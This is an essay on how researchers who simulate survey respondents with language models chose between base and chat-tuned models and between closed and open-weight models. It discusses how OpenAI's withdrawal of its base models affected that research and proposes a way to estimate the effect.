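In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used only chat-tuned models to simulate classic experiments such as Milgram's study of obedience. They chose OpenAI's API because many people used it, and left other models for later, partly because most couldn't handle the long Milgram prompts. They don't explain why they didn't use davinci, which OpenAI was still selling.

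Because of that choice, Aher and colleagues couldn't establish why the newest models simulated people with unusually accurate knowledge. When asked for facts such as the melting point of aluminum, most of these simulated people gave exactly the right figure, which few real people know. The researchers suspected that training for truthfulness had caused this. A base model from the same generation would have been the natural comparison.

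Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared four base models with five chat-tuned ones, all from OpenAI and AI21. They used log probabilities to measure the models' answers to Pew survey questions. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the answers of OpenAI's chat-tuned models leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer. The study depended on companies selling both kinds of model and returning probabilities for both. Even with this access, Santurkar and colleagues couldn't be sure that one of AI21's "base" models hadn't been instruction-tuned.

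By 2024, researchers who wanted base models were combining closed and open ones. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, used davinci-002 to write about 10,000 life stories from prompts such as "Tell me about yourself." They then put each story before a set of Pew survey questions and had open-weight base models answer as its narrator. They chose davinci-002 because it was the largest base model they could get at the time, and called chat-tuned models "completely unsuitable for this task" because their stories were short and evasive.

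They also tested this on the survey itself, measuring the average distance between simulated and human answers and counting errors as larger the further they were from the right answer on the scale. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.227, the chat-tuned version scored 0.413, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed chat-tuned model they tried, scored 0.443. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057.

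Most of the same group then stopped using davinci-002. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) used three open-weight base models to generate longer life stories in the form of interviews. They wanted "greater diversity between generated backstories" and argued that chat-tuned models tend toward one liberal, professional and cautious voice. According to Grief-Albert and colleagues, two other teams, Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, chose base models for their 2025 studies because the opinions of chat-tuned ones were skewed.

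Other researchers moved to open-weight models but still used chat-tuned ones. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, all instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

| Study | Year | Main models | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-3 davinci | Closed base |
| Aher and colleagues | 2022, revised 2023 | Eight from OpenAI, from text-ada-001 to GPT-4 | Closed chat-tuned |
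| Santurkar and colleagues | 2023 | Nine from OpenAI and AI21 | Closed, both kinds |
| Moon and colleagues | 2024 | davinci-002, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B | Closed base for the stories, open base for the surveys |
| Kang, Moon and colleagues | 2025 | Mistral Small 24B, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | Open base for the stories |
| *Survey Response Generation* | 2025 | Ten from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families | Open chat-tuned |
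| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | 45 models | Closed chat-tuned, open of both kinds |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | 2026 | Three matched pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 | Open of both kinds, one closed chat-tuned |

In these examples, open-weight base models replaced closed ones between 2023 and 2025. Chat-tuned models were there from the beginning.

### What laboratory staff can do

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic were able to use an internal base model in experiments for their essay on persona selection. Researchers outside the company can repeat only some of the essay's experiments, and mostly on different models.

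| Experiment | What it requires | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Letting the model finish the user's message | Run it on an open-weight chat-tuned model |
| Coin flip on Sonnet 4.5's base model | The base model | Run it on an open-weight base model |
| Secret goal on Claude Opus 4 | Writing the start of the Assistant's reply | Try it on Claude Opus 4.5 until January 22, 2027 |
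| Cat poem on Claude Opus 4.6 | Sending text without the chat format | Run it on an open-weight chat-tuned model |

An outsider could, for example, run the whole coin-flip test on Olmo 3 32B and its chat-tuned version. If only the chat-tuned version favored the side that led to the harmless task, that would be good evidence that post-training can create such a preference. The test wouldn't show whether Anthropic's result for Claude depends on the wording of the prompts, or whether a larger model behaves differently.

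Some of the questions that only lab staff can answer matter in practice, such as whether the most capable base models are still better emulators than their chat-tuned versions. Someone at Anthropic or OpenAI could probably find out in a few days.

The shutdowns explain only part of this inequality. Anthropic apparently never offered its customers a base model. OpenAI did, but the inequality there comes mainly from its decision not to sell the base versions of GPT-4 and later models. Shutting down davinci-002 in 2026 added little, because that model was small and dated.

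### Did the withdrawal change which models researchers use?

Around the time OpenAI closed public access to code-davinci-002, ChatGPT made chat-tuned models familiar to people who had never used a completions endpoint, OpenAI sharply cut its prices for chat-tuned models, and open-weight models were improving quickly. Any of these three changes could have led a researcher to stop using closed base models.

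The dates suggest that the later shutdowns did not have a large effect. Aher and colleagues and Johnson and Obradovich chose chat-tuned models while davinci was still on sale. In 2024, Moon and colleagues used davinci-002 for the stories but ran their surveys on open-weight models, although they could have used davinci-002 for both. By April 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the shutdown, Kang, Moon and colleagues had stopped using davinci-002 for the stories as well. They explain why they wanted base models but not why they stopped using that one.

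Better open-weight models are a plausible reason. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used simulated participants to predict which published findings would replicate, and the open models performed as well as the proprietary one or better.

There is also some evidence that the withdrawal mattered. Moon and colleagues chose davinci-002 for its size, so they would presumably have preferred a base model from the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generation if OpenAI had sold one. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of how models handle gendered language, tested GPT models through the completions endpoint and warns that the deprecation of those models makes its results hard to reproduce. That warning might well persuade other researchers to use different models.

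To isolate the effect, someone would need to compare researchers who lost a base model with similar researchers who kept it. The end of code-davinci-002 offers a chance to do this. It came too suddenly for researchers to change their plans in advance, and Microsoft's existing cloud customers kept the model until the middle of 2024. The estimate would be

effect = (change among OpenAI's users) − (change among Microsoft's users)

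To take an invented example, if the share of new simulation papers using any base model fell from 60 to 20 percent among groups that had relied on OpenAI, and from 55 to 40 percent among groups that had used Microsoft's service, the withdrawal would account for the difference between the two falls, which is 25 points. ChatGPT and cheaper models should have affected both sets of groups about equally, so the subtraction removes most of their influence. The real numbers might be too small to use. Some of OpenAI's users also kept access through its researcher programme, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

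Buskirk and colleagues' collection could supply part of the data. It covers January 2019 to January 2025, which includes the withdrawals of 2023 and January 2024, and they plan to record the models each paper discusses. They would have to separate base models from chat-tuned ones, since many papers identify the model only as "GPT-3". It would be simpler to ask each paper's authors which models they had meant to use. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* lists the models it dropped, and more papers could do the same.

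### Did the move to open weights improve the research?

There is a good case that moving to open models has helped the research. AI Snake Oil recommended open models such as BLOOM in March 2023, when OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open weights whenever they can, because a saved copy never changes and gives the full probability distribution. Some recent experiments would have been impossible on any API. For example, Jang and colleagues mixed the weights of base and chat-tuned models.

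Moon and colleagues wrote that their simulated subjects "will be available always". This has held up fairly well, even though davinci-002, which generated the subjects' life stories, has been withdrawn. The team published the 10,000 stories, and anyone can download the models used to answer the surveys. Researchers could generate more stories with a different base model.

In a more ambitious follow-up study, Kang, Moon and colleagues produced about 40,000 stories averaging 2,500 tokens. Their simulated Democrats and Republicans misjudged each other in much the same way as real ones. Open weights made it cheaper to work at this scale, but most of the progress seems to have come from the interview format and from a second model that rejected contradictory answers.

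The main drawback is hardware, because a group that can run only small models may get much worse results. In Moon and colleagues' tests, the small base model Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.416 from the human answers, compared with 0.227 for the 70B version. Size may matter less for short interviews like Grief-Albert and colleagues', where the larger Olmo model had no such advantage. Michaelov and colleagues point to public services in the United States and Europe that let researchers work with the internals of open-weight models for free.

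Researchers could have had these benefits without the shutdown by using open weights alongside davinci-002, but the shutdown may have pushed some of them to start sooner. For people who simulate populations, that probably outweighs what they lost. Researchers who had spent years studying the characters of code-davinci-002 benefited much less. They still have their saved transcripts, but no open-weight model will continue them in the same way.
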